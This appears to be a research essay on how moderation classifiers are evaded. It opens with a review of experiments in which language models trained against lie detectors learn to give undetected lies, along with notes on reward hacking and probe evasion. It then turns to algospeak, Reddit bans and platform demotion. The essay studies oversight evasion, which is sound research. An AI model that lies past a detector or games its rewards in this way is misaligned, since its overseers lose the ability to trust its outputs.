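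However, many of the lies that the detector missed at a true positive rate of 57% still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also flagged more truthful answers.

### Closeness to the starting model

The GRPO runs included a KL penalty with weight β. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought the share of lies close to zero. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the lowest values of β the text also became formulaic. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies, apparently because the training data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn from.

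The KL penalty works much like c in the game between the Jury and the Contestant, because it penalises answers that are unusual for the starting model, even if they pass the detector. It can keep a model honest only if the starting model is fairly honest. Cundy and Gleave began with a model that Meta had already trained for honesty, and they warn that results could differ for a model without such training.

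### Why exploration matters

The model trained with DPO lied much less, in under 25% of its answers at realistic true positive rates. It lied gradually more often as the detector got worse, without the sudden jump seen under GRPO. Changing β made no significant difference.

Cundy and Gleave explain this by exploration, the model's opportunity to try out answers and learn from their scores. Under GRPO, a reward model trained on the labelled pairs scores the model's own answers. If one of these is a lie that the detector misses, it scores higher than the truthful answers to the same question, and training makes similar lies more likely. More of them then appear in the next batch, where training can refine whatever made them succeed.

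DPO never scores the model's own answers. It trains the model on one truthful and one deceptive answer to each question, both written in advance by other models. The model can learn how often labellers preferred lies overall, but it has little chance to learn why some lies passed and others did not. In the strategic game, only the GRPO model learns the classifier's behaviour fairly well. The same limit on what the model could learn applied to Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment.

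Some evidence supports the explanation that evasion depends on knowing what the detector misses. When Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a reward model trained on the exact rewards, the model it trained generally lied more at a given detector true positive rate. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes a related problem in which a robot that learns from a classifier's reward can reach situations unlike the classifier's training data, where the classifier wrongly reports success. The paper's remedy is to have a person label some of these situations during training.

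But GRPO also used a separate reward model, so the two methods differed in more than the amount of exploration. Running DPO on the model's own fresh answers would test the effect of exploration more directly. A model also may not need to search widely to find a shortcut. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models trained with GRPO in small grid worlds quickly settled on a forbidden shortcut that went unpunished when a supervisor was absent. The shortcut consistently scored higher than the other attempts in its group, so training reinforced it, and the models hardly explored alternatives.

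### Results for larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model ended up about equally far from its starting point.

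The main measure was the undetected deception rate, the share of all answers that were lies the detector missed. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the rate fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The larger models ended with a lower rate than they had before reinforcement learning, so training reduced missed lies as well as detected ones. The decline with model size was clear for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, but much less certain below that.

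The rate was as high as 14%, even with a detector that catches 99% of lies, probably partly because Hollinsworth and colleagues measured every model with the same strict threshold of 0.999. That threshold caught only about 80% of lies in the 2025 study, so their count may include lies that the detector would have flagged at its training threshold.

Larger reward models were more likely to favour undetected lies, at least with weaker detectors, but larger models still did better because the larger starting models lied less. In most comparisons, the starting model's rate of undetected lies influenced the final rate about as much as the reward model's preference did.

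The favourable results came with few false positives as long as the detector's training data resembled the conversations it had to classify. At a true positive rate of 90%, it flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers for all models above 1 billion parameters. When the researchers trained the detector on a different dataset, it flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models at the same true positive rate. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figure was roughly 50% at a true positive rate of 99%.

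Such error rates would be hard to accept on a platform. If 100 of 1,000 posts are harmful and a classifier catches 90 of them, then at a false-positive rate of 3% it also flags 27 harmless posts. At 30%, it flags 270 harmless posts, three times the number of harmful posts it catches.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a version without expensive labellers, in which every flagged answer received a low reward. This is closer to how a moderation classifier would work in training. Undetected deception stayed at roughly 10 to 20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies, similar to the original method. Even very high false-positive rates did not noticeably increase it, but the study did not examine how penalising so many truthful answers affected the model's other abilities.

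### From lies to harmful posts

Moderation creates the same incentive to evade the detector wherever harmful content that the classifier misses is more engaging than harmless content. A better classifier, a stronger penalty for moving away from a harmless starting model, and less exploration should each make training less likely to produce such content.

The threshold of about 0.7 does not apply to other settings. Cundy and Gleave expect it to depend on the dataset, and it probably depends on the rewards too. If an undetected lie earned a reward of 5 instead of 2, even a model that lied at random would gain from lying unless the detector caught at least two thirds of its lies. When harmful content is very engaging, a classifier may need to be much more accurate than the experiments suggest.

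Lies are also easier to define than harm. Each conversation in these studies came with the facts needed to check an answer, whereas people often disagree about whether a post is harmful. The detector was a probe on a language model's activations, which may reveal that an answer is false. But a hateful post can be sincere, and a post written by a person has no activations to examine. Moderation classifiers that work from text can also miss a large share of harm, as Hu's test showed.

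Two differences make evasion less likely on a platform than in the lie experiments. An undetected lie in the experiments earned a reward of 2 however it was written, so only the KL penalty discouraged disguise. On a platform, a disguised post may attract fewer readers. Many harmless posts are also engaging, whereas in the experiments the truth always earned less than an undetected lie.

Both studies used the detector to label data rather than to penalise the model directly during reinforcement learning. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work in which models learned to evade such probes when penalised by them directly, unless the KL penalty was strong enough or the developers weighted the probe's penalty suitably. Cundy and Gleave cite a finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that penalising visible signs of misbehaviour can leave the misbehaviour in place.

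### Conditions for compliance and evasion

The proofs below hold only within their models, and the experimental results come from one dataset of invented conversations. The entries based on analogy extend these findings to moderation, which neither lie-detector study tested.

| Condition | Expected outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Every change that would pass costs more than passing is worth | No disguise | Proof (Hardt and colleagues) |
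| Shortcuts can match the scores of genuine effort with less effort | Gaming under any rule that rewards higher scores | Proof (Kleinberg and Raghavan) |
| No such substitution is possible | Some weighted sum of the scores induces genuine effort | Proof (Kleinberg and Raghavan) |
| The features that people change have no effect on the quality that matters | No improvement | Proof (Miller and colleagues) |
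| GRPO with a detector that catches under about 70% of lies and a moderate or weak KL penalty | Mostly undetected lies | Experiment (Cundy and Gleave) |
| GRPO with a detector that catches over 90% of lies | Mostly honest answers, with some undetected lies | Experiment (both lie-detector studies) |
| GRPO with a detector that catches about 70% of lies and a strong KL penalty towards an honest model | Mostly honest answers | Experiment (Cundy and Gleave) |
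| DPO on answers written in advance | Mostly honest answers, with more lies as the detector gets worse | Experiment (Cundy and Gleave) |
| Detector trained on unfamiliar data | Many more false positives | Experiment (Hollinsworth and colleagues) |
| Engaging harm, a classifier that misses much of it, and continuous training on the model's own posts | Evasion | Analogy with the lie experiments |
| Disguise that loses much of the audience, or several classifiers with different weaknesses | Compliance | Analogy with the proofs |

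## How do people on real platforms change their language when posts are moderated?

When a platform restricts particular words, some users respell or replace them and keep posting. When it closes whole communities, many members leave the platform, and those who stay use far fewer of the hateful words that researchers know to look for. People learn from moderation much as a model does under GRPO. They post, see which posts disappear or get few views, and adjust their next post.

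People can also move to another site, which a model in training cannot do. A better classifier might find harmful posts that people have reworded and kept on the original platform, but that platform cannot moderate posts that have moved elsewhere, and its flagged rate no longer includes them.

### Instagram's restrictions on pro-eating-disorder tags

Pro-eating-disorder communities present anorexia and bulimia as ways of life rather than illnesses. Instagram tried to limit them by blocking searches for some hashtags they used and attaching warnings to others. In a 2016 study of about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech found that users had switched to recognisable misspellings of these tags, and that the misspellings became more complex over time.

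Participation and support for disordered eating were 15 to 30% higher in the communities that used the altered tags. According to Georgia Tech's summary of the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), posts under these tags were also more severe, mentioning self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

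The comparison cannot establish the claim in Georgia Tech's full headline that banning words makes things worse. People in the greatest distress may have been the first to look for a less visible space, in which case the altered tags would contain more severe posts even if nobody's condition had changed. Engagement is also hard to compare because Instagram had made some of the original tags unsearchable. That alone would have reduced the number of people reading posts under those tags, making the altered tags look more popular. There was also no similar community whose tags Instagram had left unrestricted, so it is unclear how much these communities would have grown without the restrictions.

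Evasion may not be the only reason for the misspellings. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied over two million Instagram posts and treated unusual spelling as a way for members to show that they belong. Unusual spellings became more frequent and more extreme over time, and newcomers drove the change. Newcomers who used the most altered spellings tended to stay active for longer, and posts with more altered spellings received more likes. If altered spellings both attract likes and avoid restrictions, it is difficult to say whether engagement or moderation caused the change.

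The Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing anyone who selects them links to organisations that offer help. Instagram could also suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. Users would then have less reason to respell a tag, since the original would still work. The study did not test these proposals.

Newer pro-eating disorder content relies less on altered spellings. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos that convey their message partly through images and sounds the community understands. Some of the imagery comes from pop culture and had little to do with eating disorders before the early 2020s. A classifier trained on older posts would not have learned the connection, and one that flagged every use of the imagery would mostly flag posts by ordinary fans.

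### Altered words in harmless posts

Algospeak is words that people alter to get past automated moderation while keeping them readable for their audience. The term is most closely associated with TikTok, where many people who use algospeak are not hiding anything harmful. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) reports that users worry about losing posts over words such as "lesbian" or "dead". In an interview with Yates of the University of Illinois, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship" and says that TikTok's moderation disproportionately affects people who are already marginalised.

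In 2022 interviews, nineteen TikTok creators described how they learned what to avoid in videos on subjects including sex education, sexual assault awareness, race and LGBTQ+ life. Many worked by trial and error. One said a video about LGBTQ+ issues reached viewers only on the eleventh attempt, after much rewording. Another wrote the word "harassment" in an educational video, and TikTok removed the video for harassment. Several thought TikTok gradually began to detect the substitutes they used for risky words, which forced them to find new ones.

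These accounts show what creators believed about the classifier, and their beliefs may be wrong. A creator whose video gets few views cannot tell whether TikTok suppressed it or viewers ignored it. One interviewee who discussed abortion openly was surprised that others felt the need to disguise the word. The interviewers also recruited people because they already used algospeak, so the interviews do not show how common it is.

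These creators resemble the qualified Contestant in Hardt and colleagues' model, who has to make an effort to pass a threshold set to account for people who game the classifier. The classifier wrongly flags their harmless posts, so they have the extra work of changing the words while keeping the same message.

A platform would make many errors if it treated altered spelling as a sign of harm. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are harmful, and that 30% of the harmful posts and 10% of the harmless ones contain altered words. A rule that flags altered words would catch 30 harmful posts and 90 harmless ones. If a developer used those flags as training labels, the next classifier would be even more likely to flag posts by people who had changed their spelling because of earlier moderation mistakes.

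People also alter words for reasons other than evading moderation. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* notes that some users want only certain people to understand them. This can protect a group that attracts abuse, because hostile readers may not understand its posts.

### What Reddit's 2015 bans changed

The best evidence that moderation can reduce harmful language comes from Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums. In June 2015, Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for ridiculing overweight people, and in August it banned r/CoonTown, a forum for racist hatred of Black people. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum. They matched each member with a similar user from related forums that were still open, based on account age, comment score and number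 of posts.

| | r/fatpeoplehate members | Matched users | r/CoonTown members | Matched users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped posting on Reddit | 21.2% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Deleted their account | 12.0% | 11.2% | 21.3% | 13.4% |

Members left at a higher rate than matched users, but most stayed. Those who stayed posted less as the year went on, but the matched users did too, so the ban does not seem to have changed how much the remaining members wrote.

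To test whether the bans changed what members wrote, the researchers built a list of hate words for each banned forum. A program picked the 100 words that most distinguished the forum from the rest of Reddit. Raters then read examples of each word in use and kept only those that mostly expressed hate, which left 18 words for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown. Before the bans, members used these words more often than the matched users did. Afterwards, that gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown.

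The researchers also checked whether members of the banned subreddits brought hate speech to other subreddits. They identified 1,201 subreddits where former r/fatpeoplehate members had at least doubled their posting, and 275 for r/CoonTown. Hate speech rose somewhat in the subreddits that received r/CoonTown members, but the researchers did not attribute the rise to the ban. Overall, they found no significant change in hate speech among either newcomers or existing members.

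However, the word lists came entirely from posts written before the first ban. If former members had switched to new expressions, the count would also have fallen. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss hateful terms, and that abuse is more complex than particular words. The lists are therefore a weak test of whether people switched to other words, even though nobody was trying to evade the lists.

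The full lists of 100 words are somewhat more informative, because they include terms that are common in racist or fat-shaming arguments but also have ordinary uses. By this measure, the gap shrank by 82% for r/fatpeoplehate but by only 59% for r/CoonTown. Some former r/CoonTown members may have dropped the slurs and kept making racist arguments in more neutral language. They may equally have been discussing subjects such as welfare in an ordinary way.

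It still seems unlikely that all the abuse moved into new words. People need a place to learn a new code, and Reddit had closed the main ones. Members set up replacement forums immediately after the bans, but Reddit banned these too or they died out within weeks. The bans also removed the audience that had upvoted the abuse. A former member who posted the same insult in a video game forum would probably have received fewer upvotes, however they worded it. Instagram restricted the labels but left the community in place, so its members could still reward one another under a new label.

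Milder measures against a community have weaker effects. Reddit can "quarantine" a subreddit, which leaves it open but puts it behind a warning and makes it harder to find. According to the review of earlier work in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), quarantines substantially reduced recruitment but did little to change the behaviour of existing members. A quarantine may therefore slow a harmful community's growth without making its average post less harmful.

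### Moving to other sites

Chandrasekharan and colleagues note that the bans may have worked for Reddit while moving the behaviour elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) studied two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them: r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Both new sites had significantly fewer active users, newcomers and posts than the original forums.

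The average user posted more often after the move, mainly because less active members had stayed behind. When the researchers matched individual accounts across the two sites, they found that the people who moved had already been the most active on Reddit, and that their own activity had fallen.

After the move, former r/The_Donald users became more toxic and hostile when they wrote about their usual targets, such as Democrats. Among incels, most changes were not statistically significant. The r/The_Donald community was left smaller, with more extreme posts. Whether total harm fell depends on how much weight one gives to the number of readers and to the risk that a few committed members become more radical.

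A site that receives banned users can become more toxic even if those users post less in total. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) studied four waves of Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020 and their effects on Voat, an alternative site with a similar format. Toxicity doubled in Voat's general-interest communities. In most months, fewer than 5% of newcomers reached a central position in the network of users, so they did not change these communities by taking over leading roles. Until 2018, so many arrived that they formed their own social circles alongside the existing ones. After that, the old hierarchy had flattened and newcomers fitted into a community that was already toxic.

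This is displacement to another site, but the doubling on Voat cannot be compared directly with the 80% fall among former members on Reddit. Voat was much smaller, and the Voat study measured toxicity in general-interest communities, while the Reddit study counted hate words used by particular people. To estimate the total change in harm, researchers would need to follow the same people across both sites and apply the same measure to everything they wrote.

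It is hard to track people across sites because their accounts rarely share an identity. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* warns against treating mentions of another site as evidence that users moved there. The studies it reviews suggest that migration varies between groups. Some members of both r/fatpeoplehate and GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, moved to Voat, but GreatAwakening members were more likely to rebuild their old connections. QAnon supporters later moved from Voat to Poal.

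A ban can instead send a few people towards help. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) looked at r/exredpill, a subreddit for people who want to leave the "manosphere", a group of online communities hostile to women. After Reddit banned r/Braincels, an estimated 46 more of its former users than expected posted in r/exredpill, an increase of 95%. After the ban of r/MGTOW, the increase was 21 users, or 23%. Both increases are tiny compared with the size of the banned communities, and posting in a recovery forum does not prove that someone has changed their views.

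### What coded language costs its users

A code protects a message only if the classifier cannot read it, and many human readers may not understand it either. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe this trade-off mathematically. Let d be the amount of alteration, U(d) the share of readers who still understand the post, and D(d) the probability that a detector flags it. They suggest that understanding falls along an S-shaped curve,

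U(d) = 1/(1 + e^(α(d − β))),

where α sets how steeply it falls and β is the amount of alteration at which half of the readers are lost. An author who wants to be understood without being caught would choose the d that maximises

U(d) · (1 − D(d)).

β is higher for communities whose members share a lot of background, because they can understand more heavily coded posts than strangers can. As an invented example, let α be 2, and let β be 4 for insiders and 1 for outsiders. Suppose a detector flags 90% of plain posts (d = 0) and 30% of heavily coded ones (d = 3), and the platform removes flagged posts before anyone sees them.

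| | Outsiders who understand it | Insiders who understand it | Outsiders reached after moderation | Insiders reached after moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain post | 88% | nearly 100% | 9% | 10% |
| Coded post | 2% | 88% | 1% | 62% |

A user who writes for insiders reaches six times as many of them with coded posts as with plain ones. Plain posts work better for persuading the public, even though the platform removes most of them. In both cases, moderation reduces the number of outsiders who receive the message. Coded posts restore much of the insider audience, so whether they do less harm than the plain posts they replace depends on whom the message harms. Propaganda works only if outsiders understand it, whereas encouragement to self-harm can harm insiders.

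To test the trade-off, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered each one in seven ways and to five degrees, which gave 700 versions. They then tested how well seven language models could detect the misinformation and, separately, reconstruct the altered words. As alteration increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and type of alteration, and reconstruction fell significantly in 33.

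For one type of alteration, meaning was lost well before detection failed. GPT-4o-mini could reconstruct fewer than half of the altered words after about one change per statement, but the model didn't miss half of the misinformation until there were 2.7 changes per statement (3.7 according to an appendix to the paper). A classifier can apparently flag a statement without being able to decode it. Some other types weakened detection while leaving reconstruction largely intact, so the risk of confusing readers doesn't reliably prevent people from evading moderation.

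No people took part in either test. A model had to recover the original words almost exactly, whereas a person can often grasp a sentence's meaning from context, and a regular member of a community may already know the code. The test may therefore overstate how many readers would fail to understand a coded post. Fillies and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that experiments with human readers are still needed.

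Studies of real platforms have measured engagement with coded posts but not whether readers understood them, and they show no clear loss of engagement. On Instagram, the more heavily altered posts received more likes, though probably mostly from people who knew the code. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) found that far-right users on TikTok spread their messages through many separate sounds, whose combined engagement was "certainly not negligible". Measuring the audience for each post or sound separately would therefore understate the total reach. But few of the hateful videos disappeared during the study, even when the hate was explicit, so the survival of coded videos does not prove that the coding protected them.

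A smaller audience could also be more vulnerable. People who find an altered eating-disorder tag are more likely to be looking for that content than people who come across the ordinary tag by chance. If the altered tag means a post reaches a tenth as many people, but each is ten times as likely to be harmed, it has not reduced the harm.

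## Does moderation push content to just below the line of what is banned?

If a platform removes every post above a certain level of harm, and engagement rises with harm up to that level, an author who wants attention does best by posting just below it. Several studies show that hostile or low-quality content often attracts engagement, but they do not show that engagement peaks just below the banned line. Platforms that worry about such a peak demote borderline content, leaving it up but showing it to fewer people. Most published results on demotion come from the companies themselves.

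### Zuckerberg's note of 2018

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made the best-known version of this argument in a note on content governance dated 15 November 2018. The Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport (2020) published the full text among its correspondence with the company. Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content, on average, as it gets close to the line of what is banned, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". His two examples, from before Facebook changed its ranking, were photos close to nudity and offensive posts that fell outside the company's definition of hate speech. He thought the pattern might also apply to the groups people join.

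His remedy was to train AI systems to detect borderline content and reduce its distribution as it becomes more sensational, so that authors gain nothing by approaching the line. He thought moving the line would not solve the problem, because the same pattern would appear next to the new line.

Zuckerberg attributed the claim to "our research" but gave no engagement figures, sample size or method. He illustrated the problem and the remedy with two graphs. Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft, observes in *Do Not Recommend* (2022), a study of demotion, that the graphs "look mathematical, but are not". Five months after the note, Facebook said in *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) that it was still "working to understand" borderline content.

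The claim could mean that engagement rises steadily with harmfulness, so the most engaging permitted posts are always those nearest the line. In that case, the line does not create the demand, and authors would go further without it. The claim could also mean that the line itself attracts interest, because people are curious about what is almost forbidden. Gillespie reads the note this second way. He calls the idea a very specific theory of culture and taste, and doubts that it is correct. A researcher could test the theory by comparing engagement with the same kinds of post before and after a platform changed its rules.

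### What removal and demotion reward

Suppose a post's harmfulness h runs from 0 to 1 and its engagement is 1 + h. If the platform removes everything above 0.8, the most engaging remaining post has h = 0.8.

Now suppose that the platform also multiplies the reach of every post from h = 0.5 upward by 1 − 2(h − 0.5). The engagement of such a post becomes

(1 + h)(1 − 2(h − 0.5)) = 2(1 − h²),

which falls from 1.5 at h = 0.5 to 0.72 at h = 0.8. The best choice is now 0.5.

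The penalty must be steep enough to cancel the extra engagement. If the platform multiplied reach by 1 − 0.5(h − 0.5) instead, the best choice would be 0.75, barely below the line. In this example, 0.5 becomes the best choice only if the multiplier falls by more than two thirds of a point for each point of h.

So far the platform has known the true h, but a real platform has only a classifier's score. Suppose an author can reword a post so that its score falls by 0.2, but this lowers its engagement by c. A post with a true harmfulness of 0.7 then scores 0.5, keeps its full reach and gets engagement of 1.7 − c. If c is below 0.2, this is more than the undisguised post at 0.5 gets.

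| Rule | Best undisguised post | Its engagement | Best disguised post | Its engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal above 0.8 | h = 0.8 | 1.8 | h = 1.0 | 2.0 − c |
| Removal above 0.8, reduced reach from 0.5 | h = 0.5 | 1.5 | h = 0.7 | 1.7 − c |

If c is 0.1, adding the penalty lowers the true harmfulness of posts from 1.0 to 0.7. Demotion therefore helps even when authors disguise their posts, although the classifier's scores would show a larger fall, to 0.5. The penalty works to the extent that the score tracks harm and disguise is difficult. Similarly, in the theory of strategic classification, the outcome depends on how hard it is to change in order to pass.

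Zuckerberg's objection to moving the line is weaker in this example. If the platform removed everything above 0.5, authors would post right up to the new line, but their posts would be as mild as under the penalty. The advantage of demotion is that people who do not write for attention can keep their posts. Someone who sincerely posts something at h = 0.6 would lose the post under the stricter rule, but under the penalty keeps it with 80% of its reach.

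### Does engagement rise towards the line?

The largest independent study of toxicity and participation is *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, by Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024). According to City, University of London, it covers more than 500 million comments over 34 years. The comments come from eight platforms, from the early discussion network Usenet to recent social media. Avalle and colleagues found that long conversations were consistently more toxic, that toxic language did not always drive people away, and that toxicity did not necessarily escalate as a discussion went on.

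These patterns held on every platform even though the platforms had different rules, so they do not depend on one company's moderation. But the classifier in the study measured rudeness and disrespect, not how close a comment came to breaking a platform's rules. A rude comment about a football referee may be toxic without coming close to breaking any rule. Long conversations may also be toxic because they give people more time to quarrel, in which case participation causes toxicity rather than the reverse.

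*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on cause and effect, from an experiment that hid toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The 742 participants had installed a browser extension that tracked their behaviour, as one of the researchers explains in *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025). Those who saw less toxicity spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. They also wrote posts that were less toxic, so a platform that hides toxic content may reduce the amount that people produce. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found evidence that toxicity arouses curiosity.

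Kalra (2024) ran a much larger experiment with five million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, replacing the engagement ranking with randomly chosen posts. Exposure to toxic posts (hateful content against minorities) fell by 27%, but use of the platform fell by 35%, so people may have seen less hate mainly because they saw fewer posts. A later version of the paper, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), attributes the fall in toxic shares more to people viewing fewer posts than to a lower probability of sharing a toxic one.

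Platform employees have seen more of the relevant data. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with participants from seven large platforms. Many of them had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially on politics and health. Facebook found the same pattern in a 2019 internal analysis that used its own quality scores. In another internal analysis, from 2020, users called the posts with the very highest reach "bad for the world" more often than average.

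Cunningham and colleagues warn that the relationship between quality and engagement is hard to infer from the posts users see. If a feed ranks by both quality and predicted engagement, a low-quality post needs high predicted engagement to appear, while a high-quality post can appear without it. Among the posts shown, higher quality will then tend to go with lower engagement, even if the two are unrelated across all posts.

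Two studies in the summary, however, found more problematic content in chronological feeds than in engagement-ranked ones. Users with a chronological feed saw 70% more content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram. On Twitter, they saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts, a category close to borderline content. In both studies, the engagement ranking also penalised low-quality content, so the results may show that such penalties work, not that engagement itself favours better posts.

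The loss of engagement from demotion may also shrink over time. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube's watch time was down 0.5% three weeks after it demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, but higher than a comparison group's after three months. When Facebook removed many quality penalties for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Chhabra, De and Duskin, 2026) also suggests that safer ranking need not reduce engagement. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with a browser extension that 9,386 people kept for at least a week, and reports less polarisation without a loss of engagement. However, the outcome was polarisation, and a post can be polarising without being close to what is banned.

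### Does reduced reach change what people write?

Late removal does little to discourage an author who wants attention. Northeastern Global News (2025) describes a study of 2.6 million Facebook posts in which the median post gained half its engagement within three hours. Facebook removed fewer than 1% of the posts. Demotion can take effect as soon as a post appears, but it can influence authors only if they notice their audience has shrunk.

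Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, compared the effects of hiding and deleting Facebook comments. They used 412 million comments by adults in the United States, which a classifier had scored for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold from readers who kept the default setting. Above a higher threshold, it usually deleted the comment and warned the commenter. Comments just above and just below a threshold are almost the same, so a difference in what the commenters did next is probably an effect of the moderation.

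In the week after a deletion, first-time offenders had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted, compared with an average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. The effect lasted for the four weeks of the study, although these users soon returned to commenting as often as before. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, other participants also broke the rules less after a deletion. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's later behaviour.

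The hiding result is weak evidence against Zuckerberg's idea that reduced distribution will discourage provocative content. Commenters may care little about reach, and may never learn that Facebook hid their comment. A professional publisher who checks audience figures every day would be more likely to respond. An engagement optimiser trained on those figures would respond even without information about the penalty. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues add that hiding might have a stronger effect at a different threshold.

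Their measure counts later comments that Facebook's own moderation hid or deleted, so it also cannot show whether users moved to just below the line. A user who became polite, one who stayed barely under the threshold and one who learned to disguise threats would all count as equally improved.

### YouTube's 70% reduction

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as ones promoting a false miracle cure or claiming that the earth is flat. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content. The videos would remain available and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

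YouTube paid people to rate videos and used their ratings to train a classifier. Each video received about nine ratings, according to YouGov. Gillespie writes that a platform can use such a classifier to exclude a video from the candidates for recommendation, so that it is never recommended, or to lower its rank. Lowering the rank is less reliable, because a video that closely matches a viewer's history may still come near the top.

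YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported that, after more than 30 changes, watch time of borderline content from "non-subscribed recommendations" in the United States had fallen by an average of 70%. YouTube compared the 28 days from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with when it first began to act.

This figure covers only watch time from recommendations in one country, so it leaves out people who found the videos through subscriptions, search or links from other sites. It also does not measure how many borderline videos creators made. Gillespie notes that outsiders can hardly confirm the figure, because YouTube's own process determines which videos count as borderline. If some creators had reworded their claims so that the classifier passed them, their watch time would have dropped out of the total even if their audience had stayed the same. The fall may still be largely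 real, because the classifier controlled the recommendations and a large cut in recommendations would reduce viewing. But the figure counts only videos that YouTube recognised as borderline, so it does not rule out displacement.

### Meta's demotions and the changes of January 2025

New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* explains that Facebook had described its approach as "remove, reduce, and inform" since 2016. According to Gillespie, Facebook seems to use the same classifiers for demotion as for removal, with a lower threshold. This makes demotion easy to add, but a disguise that lets content escape removal could also let it escape demotion.

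Facebook's treatment of borderline content has since come to depend more on users' preferences. Zuckerberg's note promised to reduce the distribution of such content by default, with a control for people who wanted to see more. *Types of Content We Demote* (2025), published by Facebook's owner, Meta, says the company makes borderline content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it". If Meta doesn't demote provocative posts for people who enjoy them, authors keep much of their reason to write them.

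Preferences may not protect everyone else either. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) audited TikTok's recommendations after a search about mental health. Avoiding videos on the subject afterwards reduced sensitive content, but 98.5 to 100% of sessions still contained at least one potentially harmful video in roughly the first 40.

In January 2025, Meta also narrowed its automated enforcement. It switched off many of the systems that had searched for violations without waiting for a user's report, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta wanted to make fewer mistakes, and it reported in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that mistaken enforcement in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. By the middle of 2026, about 91% of enforcement on Facebook and 92% on Instagram was correct, according to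 Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Meta also reports prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people see breaks its rules, which it calculates from labelled samples. It says that prevalence has stayed steady in most categories. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is an exception:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
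| First quarter of 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The figure roughly tripled, but the change in labelling makes it hard to say how much more violent content people saw. The figures and explanations come from Meta, through its own reports and two news articles, Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* and The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Meta also said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI shares weaknesses with the classifiers that enforce the rules, the prevalence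 estimate will miss some of the same harmful content.

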